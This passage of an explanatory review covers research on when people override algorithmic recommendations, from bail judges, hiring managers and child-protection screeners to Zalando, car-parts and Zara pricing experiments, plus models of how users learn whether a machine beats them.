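| Mid-Atlantic city | Release | 12% |
| Mid-Atlantic city | Detain | 54% |
| Dane County, recommendation shown | Release on a promise | 11% |
| Dane County, recommendation shown | Cash bail | 48% |

In both the city and Dane County, judges overrode harsh recommendations more than four times as often as lenient ones. The overall override rates, 18% in the city and 24% in Dane County, don't show this difference, and they depend on how often the algorithm recommends the harsh option.

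Judges also react against the algorithm less than override rates suggest. When the Dane County judge did not see the recommendation, her decision differed from it in 30% of cases. Seeing it reduced disagreement by only about 6 percentage points. She would probably have made most of the overriding decisions anyway.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that risk algorithms have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. In one laboratory study they cite, people who received an algorithm's advice changed their predictions in only 7% of cases. In Virginia, where judges often departed from an algorithm's sentencing advice, its influence seems to have declined over time. Departures tended to mean longer sentences for black defendants, which may reflect bias. Judges' private information could also produce this pattern, but only if it counted against black defendants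 more often.

### When a recommendation shields the judge from blame

A change in Kentucky had a larger effect. Before June 2011, court staff could already give judges a risk level of low, moderate or high for each defendant. A new law then added a recommendation not to require money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk. The method of calculating the levels didn't change, so the recommendation gave judges no new information about a defendant whose level they already knew.

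In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) analysed about 131,000 cases from 2011 to 2013. Lenient decisions rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants relative to high-risk defendants, for whom there was no new recommendation.

The risk levels themselves may have caused part of this rise, because the law also required judges to consider them. Albright estimated that judges had already been using them in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the rest, she found that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases just below the cutoff for high risk. If judges had been lenient in 30 of 100 such cases, they would now be lenient in 39 to 42. She also looked at people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges can see that these people are low risk without an algorithm, but leniency towards them still rose by about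 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that judges are blamed less for a mistake if they followed a recommendation. In her model, a judge is blamed if she releases someone without money bail and he commits misconduct. If she requires money, he may stay in jail, which she also dislikes. Suppose the chance of misconduct is 20% and the blame would be a loss of 10 units to her. The expected loss from leniency is then 2. Requiring money has a 50% chance of keeping him in jail, which would be a loss of 3 units to her, so the expected loss is 1.5 and she requires money. If the law now recommends leniency, she can say that she followed it, and the loss from blame might fall to 7 units. The expected loss from leniency is then 1.4, so she chooses leniency even though her view of the defendant has not changed.

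The results fit this model, but they don't establish that blame explains them. Judges who departed from the recommendation had to give a reason, and some may have complied to avoid that effort, even though a few words were enough. Others may have thought the legislature was entitled to decide how lenient the courts should be. Albright has strong evidence that the recommendation changed decisions, but only anecdotes about judges' motives, such as New York judges who said in court that the law had forced them to release people.

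Fear of blame could also explain why some judges in the mid-Atlantic city became stricter after hearing a violent case. Albright suggests that such cases may attract public attention and make leniency riskier for a judge's career. If so, the judges would be protecting themselves rather than misjudging the next defendant's risk.

If fear of blame affects decisions, a low override rate is not good evidence that people agree with a system. A judge may follow a recommendation she thinks is wrong to protect herself from blame. She may also override a good one because the public would blame her if it failed.

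### Hiring against a job test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied hiring managers, who had less public scrutiny to worry about when they decided whether to follow a job test. The managers worked at 15 firms filling low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their skills and personality, and an algorithm rated them green (best), yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings and could hire whomever they liked.

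Turnover was a serious problem for these firms because the median worker stayed only 99 days and spent the first several weeks in paid training. The firms introduced the test at different times in different locations, so the researchers could compare people hired with and without it while allowing for other changes over time. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer.

The researchers then counted exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one from the same pool went without a job. To compare managers fairly, they divided the number of exceptions by the largest number possible. Suppose a manager has three green and two yellow applicants for two jobs, and hires one of each. She has made two exceptions, because she hired a yellow applicant ahead of two greens. Hiring both yellows would have put each of them ahead of three greens, making six exceptions. Her exception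 rate is therefore 2/6, or 33%. The average rate in the data was 22%.

Managers rejected some applicants whom the test rated green, and nobody knows how long most of them would have stayed. Hoffman and colleagues therefore compared managers with one another. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher, or roughly 10 percentage points, hired workers whose stays were 6% shorter. The opposite would be expected if managers made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed. The test lengthened stays by about 25% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

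Some of these exceptions may not have been overrides. The data do not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined an offer would seem to have ignored the test. The researchers repeated the analysis using only pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely, and the result held.

Managers hired some of the rejected applicants in a later month, so the researchers could also see how long those applicants stayed. Greens who were first passed over for a red applicant stayed 14% longer than the red one, and yellows stayed 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer, a difference that could be due to chance. This comparison may be unfair to the managers, since the applicants they later hired were probably the best of those they had rejected.

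A manager might also hire someone likely to leave sooner because that person works faster. Hoffman and colleagues checked this using output per hour for 62,427 workers at six of the firms. Workers hired by managers who made more exceptions produced slightly less per hour. That difference could be due to chance, but the data rule out all but a very small gain.

This answers the objection for speed, but not for every quality a manager might value. Someone may be honest, pleasant to work with or polite to customers without producing more per hour. But these employees worked alone on a single task, so such qualities had less chance to matter to the firm than in most jobs. The managers who hired them generally did not supervise them afterwards, so the managers had little chance to learn from their hiring mistakes. In jobs that need teamwork or more skill, a manager's impression from an interview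 may be worth more.

The results show that the managers who made the most exceptions made too many. They don't imply that firms should ban exceptions, since a manager who makes few may be making them well. A firm could instead limit the number of exceptions, which would push managers to save them for the cases where they have the best reasons.

### Call screeners who caught wrong scores

The best evidence of professionals overriding a system for good reasons comes from a technical fault in a child-protection system in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016, the county began giving its child-protection hotline staff, who decide which calls to investigate, a risk score from 1 to 20 for each call. The score drew on records about the family, such as earlier contact with child services. If the predicted risk that the authorities would have to remove a child from home was high enough, the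 system marked the call for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

The county later discovered that the system had been miscalculating some of the inputs. This mistake amounted to an experiment that no researcher could ethically have set up. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out the correct scores and compared them with the ones staff saw. Most of the errors were small, but some were large enough to change whether a call was marked as mandatory.

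Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. They investigated 66% of all calls marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those marked by mistake, even though dropping one required approval.

Staff took some account of the scores, although they would have produced much the same pattern by ignoring them and responding to the facts of each case. After the county introduced the system, staff still investigated about 45% of calls, but their choice of calls changed. For calls that a correct score would have marked as mandatory, the investigation rate rose from 58% to 71%.

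Investigations provide some evidence that the overrides were right. Among investigated calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose scores were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. Outcomes are missing here too, because nobody investigated the calls that staff dropped, so these figures leave out any dropped calls about children in danger.

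The staff were also much better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. When the displayed score was too high, their rate of investigation was lower only for scores in the highest range. It may be easier to notice an alarming fact that the score doesn't reflect than to notice that nothing in the file justifies a high score. Blame could also play a part, because dropping a call about a child who later comes to harm is worse for a worker's career than ordering a needless visit.

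"Wrong" in this study means different from what the model would have calculated with the correct data. Staff could often see the correct data in the county's records, which they could still open, and they had also heard the call, so they had unusually useful information that the model lacked. The study is strong evidence that people can catch a system working from bad data, but it doesn't show that they can improve on one that is working properly, which most of the bail judges failed to do.

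De-Arteaga and her co-authors think two other features of the job helped staff catch errors. The staff saw only a score, not the facts behind it, which may have encouraged them to look at the records themselves. They had also learned to screen calls before the county had an algorithm. Staff who have the score from the start may never develop that skill, and we can't tell from the study whether they would have caught the same errors.

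## Field studies of overrides in retail

A shop can test its managers' overrides by blocking some of them at random, because blocking a good one costs it only a little money. A court cannot run this experiment. Suppose the managers of a clothing shop want to cut the prices of 1,000 coats below what the software has set. The firm allows 500 of the cuts, chosen at random, and blocks the other 500. If the coats with cuts then earn an average profit of €20 a week and the others earn €22, overriding costs the firm about €2 per coat per week. Because the cuts were chosen at random, the two groups of coats should be alike on average, even in ways that reflect information the managers had and the software lacked. The average profit on the blocked coats therefore estimates what the other coats would have earned without the overrides.

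### How Zalando sets and overrides its prices

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two large experiments of this kind run by Zalando, an online fashion retailer with more than 50 million customers. Three of the four researchers worked for the company.

Every product starts at full price. Once discounting begins, a program forecasts each week how many units customers in each country would buy at each of 15 discount levels. A second program uses these forecasts to choose a discount between 0% and 70% that maximizes expected profit while meeting a revenue target. Safety limits, such as a maximum price change from one week to the next, restrict the choice because the forecasts can be badly wrong about prices far from the current one.

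Category managers can then propose a different discount. These fashion specialists each look after one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, and choose products whose prices they think they can improve. Pricing managers approve the proposals in batches that can contain thousands of products, and check only that the overall level of discount suits the country. Overrides can lower a price but not raise it. At the time of the study, overridden prices made up about 7% of daily price observations and accounted for 15% of revenue and 7% of profit.

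In interviews, managers gave reasons that fit two of the explanations of overriding. Some overrode the software because it had missed new trends and left the company with too much stock. Others distrusted the algorithm because they could not see how it worked.

When managers override the algorithm, they set the same discount for a product in every country. If a boot sells well in Finland at 20% off but needs 50% off in Italy, a manager who sees the Italian stock piling up will give Finnish customers 50% off too. This saves a lot of work for a manager who may be responsible for tens of thousands of products, but it gives up the algorithm's ability to set a different discount in each country, which is one of its main advantages.

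### Blocking the worst overrides, then all of them

Zalando began with the half of overrides that it forecast would perform worst, to limit the risk to its business. The first experiment covered about 32,900 products in 12 countries and lasted 15 days. The researchers put similar products into clusters and randomly chose the clusters in which to block overrides. Randomising single products could have distorted the results, because a customer who sees one of two similar boots at half price may buy it instead of the other. The category managers did not know about the experiment, so they had no reason to change their proposals.

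The second experiment lasted 13 days and covered about 650,000 products in eight countries. This time Zalando blocked every override in the randomly chosen clusters, even those that looked promising. Managers kept proposing discounts in both groups, so the researchers could compare products whose overrides took effect with products whose overrides were blocked.

The table shows how blocking affected the products that managers wanted to override. The researchers compared the change in each group's results from before the experiment, which corrects for chance differences at the start. The price changes are converted from the logarithms in their paper.

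| Overrides blocked | Price | Units sold | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: lower-rated half only | +36% | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment: all | +15% | −39% | −38% | −13% (could be chance) |
| Second experiment: lower-rated half | +15% | −27% | −21% | +11% (could be chance) |
| Second experiment: higher-rated half | +15% | −50% | −51% | −32% |

In the first experiment, blocking overrides clearly raised profit, but the 237% gain is less dramatic than it looks because it is measured against a small baseline. With the overrides in place, some of these products would have made money and others would have lost it, so together they would have earned little. A change from a €100 loss to a €137 profit would count as 237%, as would a change from a €100 profit to a €337 profit.

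The second experiment is a better guide to overriding as a whole. Without overrides, the affected products brought in much less revenue. Their profit seems to have fallen too, but the true effect could plausibly range from a 29% fall to a 4% rise. This is weak evidence that the managers were helping, and it doesn't show that they made no difference. Across all products, including the many that nobody wanted to override, revenue and profit each fell by about 4%, which could also be due to chance.

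*High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (2026) reports 23 later experiments with newer software at Zalando. In these experiments, which took place during sales events and covered 6.2 million articles, algorithmic pricing earned 6% more profit than manual pricing. The experiments compared the algorithm with people who set prices themselves, so they did not measure how much a few well-chosen overrides would improve the algorithm's prices.

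### Predicting which overrides will pay

Zalando rated each override by comparing the profit margins its own software predicted at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price. An override could get a good rating even though the algorithm had already looked for the most profitable price, because the algorithm is bound by safety limits that don't apply to managers.

Suppose a jacket is at 20% off, the forecasts suggest that 50% would be most profitable, and the algorithm may add only 10 points a week, so it chooses 30%. A manager who goes straight to 50% gets a good rating because the forecasts also favour that discount. Huelden and colleagues think some overrides did so well because the manager's judgement made it safe to exceed this limit, which exists to prevent accidents. If so, the best overrides may have succeeded less because managers had private information than because they were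 free to break a rule. The experiments did not test this explanation.

The rating, which relies on forecasts, can also count a good override as a mistake. For example, a manager may cut the price of a style early because she knows it is about to go out of fashion, when the forecasts do not yet reflect the change. Blocking overrides with poor ratings could therefore stop some of those that make the best use of private information.

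Even so, the ratings ranked the overrides roughly correctly. In the first experiment, blocking raised profit 58% less for the better-rated half of the products than for the worse-rated half. In the second, blocking the higher-rated overrides reduced profit by 32% (plausible range 11% to 54%), while blocking the lower-rated ones seemed to raise it slightly.

The size of the effect was less consistent between the experiments. The lower-rated half of products in the second had the same kind of ratings as all the products in the first, yet the estimated gain from blocking overrides fell from 237% to 11%. This is partly because the 237% was calculated from a small starting figure. The overrides in the first experiment were also more drastic, since blocking them raised prices by more than twice as much. A company that wanted to block overrides selectively would have good evidence from the larger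 experiment about which to keep, but would have to rely on the smaller one for evidence that the rest do harm.

### Why new car parts favour the buyer

An American retailer of replacement car parts ran a similar experiment on what its stores should stock. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the retailer's algorithm used local car registrations, the weather and past sales to recommend which parts to remove from the shelves. The company's buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations.

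Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, tested whether buyers were right to override recommendations to remove parts. For each part, the retailer kept it in most stores, as the buyer had decided, and removed it anyway in a random selection of the others. After 12 months, overriding had reduced profitability by 5.77%. But for parts new to the market (the growth stage), it had raised profitability by more than 23%.

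Both results can be true because most car parts are not new. If new parts brought in 5% of the profit, for example, a 23% gain on them would raise total profit by only about 1.2%, and a loss of just over 7% on everything else would outweigh that.

Buyers have an advantage over the algorithm on new parts because the retailer's sales records don't yet show which parts will eventually sell well. While a car is under warranty, its owner takes it to a dealer, who gets parts from the manufacturer. An independent retailer therefore sells few parts for a new model at first, even if it will sell many once the warranties run out. But a buyer can ask a supplier such as Bosch how many the dealers are ordering. For a part that has been on sale for ten years, the retailer's own records contain most of the relevant information, and the buyer's contacts add little.

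Kesavan and Kushwaha learned about these conversations with suppliers through interviews. The explanation is convincing, but they did not test whether buyers with better contacts made better decisions.

People also seem to have an advantage in unusual cases in business-to-business sales. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2023), in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, built a model of how each salesperson at an aluminium retailer had priced past orders. In a field experiment, salespeople who saw their own model's price for a quote earned 11% more profit on it than a control group did. Like the models that imitate bail judges, these models applied a person's usual policy more consistently than the person did. But a separate analysis, which estimated the profits from prices nobody had charged, suggested that salespeople still did better than their models on complex or unusual quotes.

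### When adjusting a forecast helps

A later experiment at a spare-parts chain had the opposite overall result. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) compared products under full automation with similar products for which merchants could change the sales forecast before an algorithm used it to decide how much to stock. Letting merchants make these changes raised profitability by an average of 4.92%.

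These merchants corrected a single input and left the rest of the calculation to the machine, whereas the buyers in the earlier experiment replaced the machine's decision with their own. Balakrishnan and her co-authors found in the laboratory that people do better when they adjust the algorithm's prediction for what they alone know. But the two car-parts experiments also involved different decisions and products, so comparing them can't show that the way of overriding caused the different results.

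Even merchants with private information can make a forecast worse. Suppose a forecast is always 10 units too high or 10 too low, and a merchant moves it by 6 units in the direction she thinks is right. If she has the direction right, the error shrinks to 4. If she has it wrong, the error grows to 16. Statisticians often judge forecasts by the average squared error, which is 100 before she intervenes. With a share p of her adjustments in the right direction, it becomes

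16p + 256(1 − p) = 256 − 240p

This is below 100 only if p is more than 0.65, so a merchant who is right 60% of the time reduces the machine's accuracy, despite having information that the machine doesn't have.

The *Web Appendix to "Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs"* generalizes this condition. An adjustment adds its own noise, so it improves accuracy only if it offsets enough of the machine's error to make up for that noise. Overall, the merchants' adjustments met this condition. However, about two-thirds of the profit gain came from the tenth of products with the highest margins, and adjustments reduced profit for some products with lower margins. Merchants still adjusted high-margin products only slightly more often than low-margin ones (82% versus 79% among established products).

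Forecasts are easier to study than prices because researchers can compare the original and adjusted forecasts with actual sales, without blocking any adjustments. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets made this comparison for about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products. Downward adjustments usually helped, especially large ones, while upward adjustments were more likely to do harm. Optimism about sales would produce this pattern. But as Kesavan and his co-authors stress, a more accurate forecast doesn't always earn more money. For example, an error of 50 units on a cheap filter may matter less than an error of two units on an expensive gearbox.

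### Old habits at Zara and visible prices at a pharmacy

Records from the Spanish fashion chain Zara are better evidence about why managers override recommendations than about how often they are right. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studied Zara's clearance sales, in which a manager in each country decided every week how far to cut prices. A program recommended the prices that should bring in the most revenue. It had raised clearance revenue by almost 6% in a 2008 trial in two countries. Managers' pay rose with revenue, so Zara expected them to follow the recommendations willingly.

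In the winter sales of 2010, managers accepted 61% of the program's price recommendations in countries where Zara owned the shops, and 46% in countries where another firm ran them under a franchise. When managers overrode the program, they usually set a lower price than it recommended, often cutting a price it had recommended leaving unchanged.

Before Zara had the program, managers followed a rule of thumb of cutting the price if the stock wouldn't otherwise sell out before the sales ended. This can reduce revenue. Suppose a shop has 100 coats left, and could sell 60 of them at €50 or all 100 at €25. A manager following the rule would choose €25 and take in €2,500 instead of €3,000. Managers seem to have kept to the old rule. For each extra week that the stock would take to run out, they were about one percentage point more likely to override the program. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest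 that managers paid too much attention to stock, which they could see and count, and too little to revenue.

The number of prices managers had to set also mattered. When it was higher, managers in countries where Zara owns the stores overrode the program more often, and franchise managers overrode it somewhat less. Both groups may have been simplifying their work, the Zara managers by putting groups of products at one price, as they had always done, and the franchise managers by leaving the prices to the program.

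Zara then changed the program's screen. In 2011 it began to show managers their revenue relative to the full-price value of their stock, which had no clear effect. In 2012 it added their own figure from the same week a year earlier. Franchise managers' acceptance of recommendations then rose by more than 9 percentage points relative to that of managers in countries where Zara ran its own stores. The earlier figure may have helped by giving managers something to compare the current one with.

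Zara changed the screen for everyone at once instead of randomising the change, and the managers in its own countries are an imperfect comparison group because they had helped to design the changes. The franchise managers who had followed the program least before 2012 improved the most, and those who had followed it most got slightly worse. Some of that would have happened anyway, because people with unusually low or high figures in one period tend to be closer to average in the next. The study also has no measure of what each override earned, and some managers may have known things about their local customers that justified a cut.

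*Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* describes an experiment in which a Chinese pharmacy chain let the managers of ten shops set their own prices, within limits, for 48 over-the-counter medicines. Headquarters had previously set these prices with the help of statistical tools. The managers changed little for two months, then raised the prices of the more expensive medicines by an average of 5.7%. Sales and revenue fell, and the losses were greatest in shops with few competitors nearby and among managers with less experience.

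The researchers think the managers focused on the price, which they could see, and underestimated how many customers it would drive away, which they had to work out. In a follow-up laboratory experiment, participants who had to click a button to see demand information raised prices more than those who saw it straight away. Repeating the task with feedback reduced the problem.

The field evidence is weaker than in the Zalando and car-parts experiments. The researchers matched the 48 medicines with similar ones in the same shops rather than relying on a random comparison, and this left only 71 combinations of medicine and shop to study. The study is also more convincing about the direction of the managers' mistake than about its cost, because the reported size of the loss is hard to interpret. A 5.7% rise in price and a 7.5% fall in units sold would reduce revenue by about 2%, but the researchers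 estimated that revenue fell by 28.7%.

Zara's managers charged too little and the pharmacy's charged too much, so the two cases show no general tendency to correct for. Both groups may have given too much weight to what they could see most easily, which was unsold stock at Zara and the price tag at the pharmacy.

Pressure from other people can have a similar effect. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* describes a study of records from a car-parts retailer whose managers overrode 48% of stocking recommendations. In 38% of all decisions they overrode the model when they probably shouldn't have, which implies that about one override in five was right. When managers overrode the model, they chose to stock less in 7% of cases for company-owned stores but 37% for independent stores, because the independent owners suspected that the model was a ploy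 to sell them more stock. This made the managers' decisions for independent stores worse.

### What profit leaves out

Those store owners had invested their own money in the parts. An owner who refuses a part that will probably sell may be right to keep the cash, even if the retailer counts the refusal as a bad decision. Customers' interests can also differ from the company's. When Zalando blocked overrides, the affected products became more expensive and fewer people bought them, so any extra profit came partly at customers' expense.

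Two weeks of profit may not capture everything that matters to the company either. Clothes that don't sell in March take up space in April, and may then need a deeper discount. But customers who see frequent discounts may learn to wait for them. The 12-month car-parts experiment is less open to this objection. None of these studies accounted for the time managers spent on overrides, or tested whether making the decisions kept them skilled enough to notice when the software fails.

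Retail is an unusually good setting for learning which overrides work. A company makes thousands of similar decisions a week, can reverse most of them, and observes sales whether it follows the manager or the algorithm. Its people also mostly agree on the goal. A bail judge has none of these advantages, and even the minority of judges who beat the algorithm could not have learned that from their own cases.

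The percentages from these experiments therefore apply to particular companies and their software. The explanation for the car-parts result should apply more widely, because people in any field can check whether the system has little relevant data and whether the person has a source of information that the system lacks. Both conditions hold for a driver who has just seen a new road open, but neither holds for one who simply dislikes the look of a familiar route.

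## Models of why users may not learn whether they beat the machine

A retailer can learn which overrides help by blocking some of them at random. Most people who override a system can learn only from their own results, which can mislead them even if they remember every result correctly.

### A slower route that usually beats the estimate

In this constructed example, a driver always takes her own route home instead of the one her app recommends. The recommended route takes 30 minutes on average and hers takes 31. Both times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, and they vary independently. Every evening she compares her time with the estimate the app displayed for its route.

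If the app displays the true average of 30 minutes, she beats the estimate whenever her drive takes less than 30. That is 1 minute, or 0.2 standard deviations, below her own average:

P(own time < 30) = Φ((30 − 31) / 5) = Φ(−0.2) ≈ 42%

Here Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations from its average. Now suppose the app's designers would rather have users arrive early than late, so the app displays a cautious 32 minutes:

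P(own time < 32) = Φ((32 − 31) / 5) = Φ(0.2) ≈ 58%

She now beats the estimate on most trips, although her route is still a minute slower on average.

To find out how often she really beats the recommended route, she would need to know how long both routes took each evening. Her route takes 1 minute longer on average. If the two times are independent, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.1 minutes, so her route is faster on Φ(−1/7.1) ≈ 44% of evenings. If the same rain and football matches slow both roads, so that their times have a correlation of 0.8, this falls to 38%. The 42% and 58% stay the same, because neither calculation uses the recommended route's actual time.

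More driving does not correct her mistake. After 500 trips her average will be very close to 31 minutes, and she will be almost certain that she saves a minute by ignoring the app. Some of the drivers who told the RAC that ignoring their sat-nav had helped may have made the same comparison. An optimistic estimate could instead persuade a driver to give up a faster route.

She could learn which route is faster by taking the recommended one on some evenings. After n trips on each route, the difference between her two averages has a standard error of 5√(2/n) minutes. A true difference of one minute is twice the standard error when n is 200, which means 400 trips, or nearly two years of evening commutes. If her route were five minutes slower, eight trips on each would be enough. Drivers who try both routes should therefore discover large mistakes fairly soon but may never discover small ones.

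### A supervisor who sees only some outcomes

A driver who chooses one road never learns how the other would have turned out. A doctor using a diagnostic system does learn the truth in some cases. A biopsy shows whether the patient had cancer, but if she doesn't take one, she may never find out. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models what someone in this position comes to believe about the machine.

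In the model, a doctor sees a long series of patients. For each one, she forms her own judgement about whether to do a biopsy, and the machine recommends for or against it. The machine is either better or worse than she is, and she doesn't know which. Her belief, b, is the probability she assigns to the machine being better. She combines her judgement, the recommendation and this belief to estimate the patient's chance of having cancer, and does a biopsy if the estimate reaches a threshold. She updates her belief only after a biopsy.

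The model allows any levels of accuracy, but suppose for illustration that the doctor diagnoses 80% of patients correctly, whether or not they have cancer. The better machine would diagnose 90% correctly and the worse one 70%. One patient in five has cancer, and the doctor takes a biopsy if the chance of cancer is at least 20%. With these numbers, when she and the machine disagree, she should follow the machine if b is above 50%, because its expected accuracy is then higher than hers, and her own judgement if b is below 50%.

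Bayes' rule tells her how to update. It is simplest in terms of odds, b/(1 − b):

new odds = old odds × (chance of this answer from the better machine) / (chance of this answer from the worse machine)

She multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, when a biopsy proves the machine right, and by 0.1/0.3, or one third, when it proves the machine wrong. One error therefore cancels out between four and five correct answers, which is reasonable because the better machine makes few errors.

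De Véricourt and Gurkan compare her with two simpler doctors. The first decides every biopsy by her own judgement and only notes what the machine recommended. Among 100 patients she takes 32 biopsies, 16 from people with cancer and 16 from people without. The better machine would typically be right in 29 of these cases and wrong in 3, which would raise the odds that she has the better machine about 40-fold. The worse machine would typically be wrong in 10, which would lower those odds by a factor of more than 100. This doctor always learns eventually which machine she has, because its recommendations don't affect which patients she biopsies.

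The second doctor never overrides the machine. If it is the better one, it sends her 26 of the 100 patients, 18 with cancer and 8 without. The odds change by

(9/7)¹⁸ × (1/3)⁸ ≈ 0.014

so they fall by a factor of about 70, even though the machine has performed exactly as the better machine should. She sees all 8 of its false alarms, but gets no credit to give it for the 72 healthy patients it correctly cleared. Her conclusion depends on how common cancer is. With these accuracies, she recognises the better machine only if more than about 33% of patients have cancer, and the worse one only if fewer than about 65% do.

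The doctor in the full model switches between these two ways of working. Suppose the machine is better and she starts out 60% confident that it is. She follows it until the accumulating false alarms push her confidence below 50%, and then she overrides it whenever they disagree. Because she is now choosing the biopsies herself, the machine's record looks good again, her confidence climbs back above 50%, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. In the long run she follows the machine for about 47% of patients and is right about 85% of the time, compared with 90% if she always followed it.

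A worse machine can produce the opposite failure. Suppose 80% of patients referred to a specialist clinic need an operation, and the surgeon operates only if she thinks a patient's chance of needing it is at least 80%. The accuracies are the same as before, and she finds out whether a patient needed the operation only by operating. If she follows the worse machine, it selects 62 of every 100 patients, and 56 of them turn out to need the operation. Her odds that it is the better machine rise by a factor of about 1,800. It also rejects 24 patients who needed the operation, but she never learns this. If she had started sceptical and relied on her own judgement, she would have noticed the machine's errors and rightly kept ignoring it. Her first impression and the luck of the early cases decide which belief she ends up with.

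### Which assumptions the failures need

Either failure requires both missing outcomes and a doctor who ignores the evidence in the unchecked cases, a habit that de Véricourt and Gurkan call verification bias. In the biopsy example, she and the better machine would agree that no biopsy was needed for about 58 patients in 100, compared with only 46 for the worse machine. Frequent agreement is therefore evidence that she has the better machine, even though she never learns the true condition of any of those patients. In the clinic example, the evidence is how often the machine recommends against surgery for someone she would have operated on, which is 22 times in 100 for the worse machine and 10 for the better one.

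De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that both failures disappear if the supervisor uses this evidence fully. Partial use can be enough. With the numbers above, the doctor would recognise the better machine if she gave unchecked cases about a third of their proper weight, and the surgeon would avoid false trust with a weight of a little over two-fifths. Someone who gets stuck is thus rational in a limited sense, because she draws the right conclusion from the cases she checks but ignores what she could learn from the others.

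Busy people may easily fall into that habit, since using the unchecked cases properly requires knowing how often each type of machine would agree with them. In the model, the doctor knows this, as well as the accuracy of both machines and her own, but a real doctor has to guess all of it. However, a real doctor may eventually hear about a tumour she missed, when the patient comes back with symptoms. If she saw every outcome, she would learn the truth.

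The model also does not assume that people dislike machines. *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, published by ESMT Berlin, the business school where both researchers work, presents as its main lesson that people may systematically override a good algorithm without having algorithm aversion. The model shows that this is possible but includes no data on how common it is.

Adding mistrust to the model can make the outcome worse or better. Suppose the doctor overreacts to the machine's errors, as many participants in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues seemed to. If she counts each error as slightly more than two, she stops cycling and rejects the better machine for good. But a surgeon with the same bias would never settle into trusting the worse machine. Giving extra weight to one's own judgement has less effect. Within limits, it only changes the level of belief at which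 the doctor starts to override, and the same failures remain.

Two further assumptions simplify the machine. First, it is either better or worse than the doctor across the board, so the best policy is to side with the better one whenever they disagree. In an extension where the best policy is to combine their judgements, the supervisor can still settle on the wrong rule, acting only when both recommend it even though one recommendation should be enough. Second, the machine's accuracy stays the same from case to case, which is more realistic for a program that reads one kind of scan than for a chatbot. *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024) notes that the success of language models on different tasks is notoriously hard to predict, and cites research in which consultants lost productivity by misjudging which tasks AI was good at. A chatbot user has to learn how accurate it is on each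 kind of task, with fewer cases of each to learn from.

### When a recommendation changes the cost of a mistake

People can also follow a recommendation they have good reason to reject. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a decision-maker who loses more from a mistake if she made it against advice. The recommendation therefore both gives her information and changes how much she would lose by being wrong. Albright explains the Kentucky bail decisions in a similar way, arguing that a recommendation shields judges from blame.

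Suppose a doctor must decide whether to scan a patient with a head injury or send him home. A needless scan costs 1 unit, and sending home someone with a brain bleed costs 9. If q is the chance of a bleed, given everything she knows, then sending him home has an expected cost of 9q and scanning has an expected cost of 1 − q. She should send him home if

9q ≤ 1 − q, which means q ≤ 10%

Now the system recommends a scan. If she sends the patient home anyway and he has a bleed, she will face an inquiry or a lawsuit that costs her personally another 10 units. Her own calculation becomes

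19q ≤ 1 − q, which means q ≤ 5%

She will therefore scan a patient with a 7% chance of a bleed, although without the penalty it would be better to send him home. In general, if a needless precaution carries a loss of c₁, a missed danger carries a loss of c₂, and missing it against advice adds a penalty of Δ, the threshold for taking the precaution falls from c₁/(c₁ + c₂) to c₁/(c₁ + c₂ + Δ).

The penalty can make even an informative recommendation harmful. Suppose a missed bleed counts as a loss of 9 and a needless scan as a loss of 1, so that a scan is worthwhile only when the chance of a bleed exceeds 10%. A doctor examines 100 patients and judges that each has a 7% chance of a bleed. Without a recommendation she sends them all home and misses 7 bleeds, for a loss of 63. The system recommends scanning the 50 patients who look riskier in its data. When its data are combined with her examination,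 the chance of a bleed is 8% for those patients and 6% for the rest. Both figures are below 10%, so a doctor who thought only of the patients would still send everyone home. A doctor who fears the penalty scans the 50 flagged patients. She catches 4 bleeds, orders 46 needless scans and misses the 3 bleeds in the other group, for a total loss of 46 + 27 = 73.

The harm arises because the recommendation adds so little to what she knows. If it had separated the patients more sharply, into groups with chances of 13% and 1%, she would have scanned the higher-risk half and the cost would have fallen to 48. McLaughlin and Spiess prove more generally that a larger penalty never makes people follow the recommendation less and never improves their decisions, as measured by the original costs. They suggest giving the recommendation that people follow too often less frequently, or giving none in borderline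 cases. In the example with 8% and 6%, giving no recommendation would bring the cost back down to 63.

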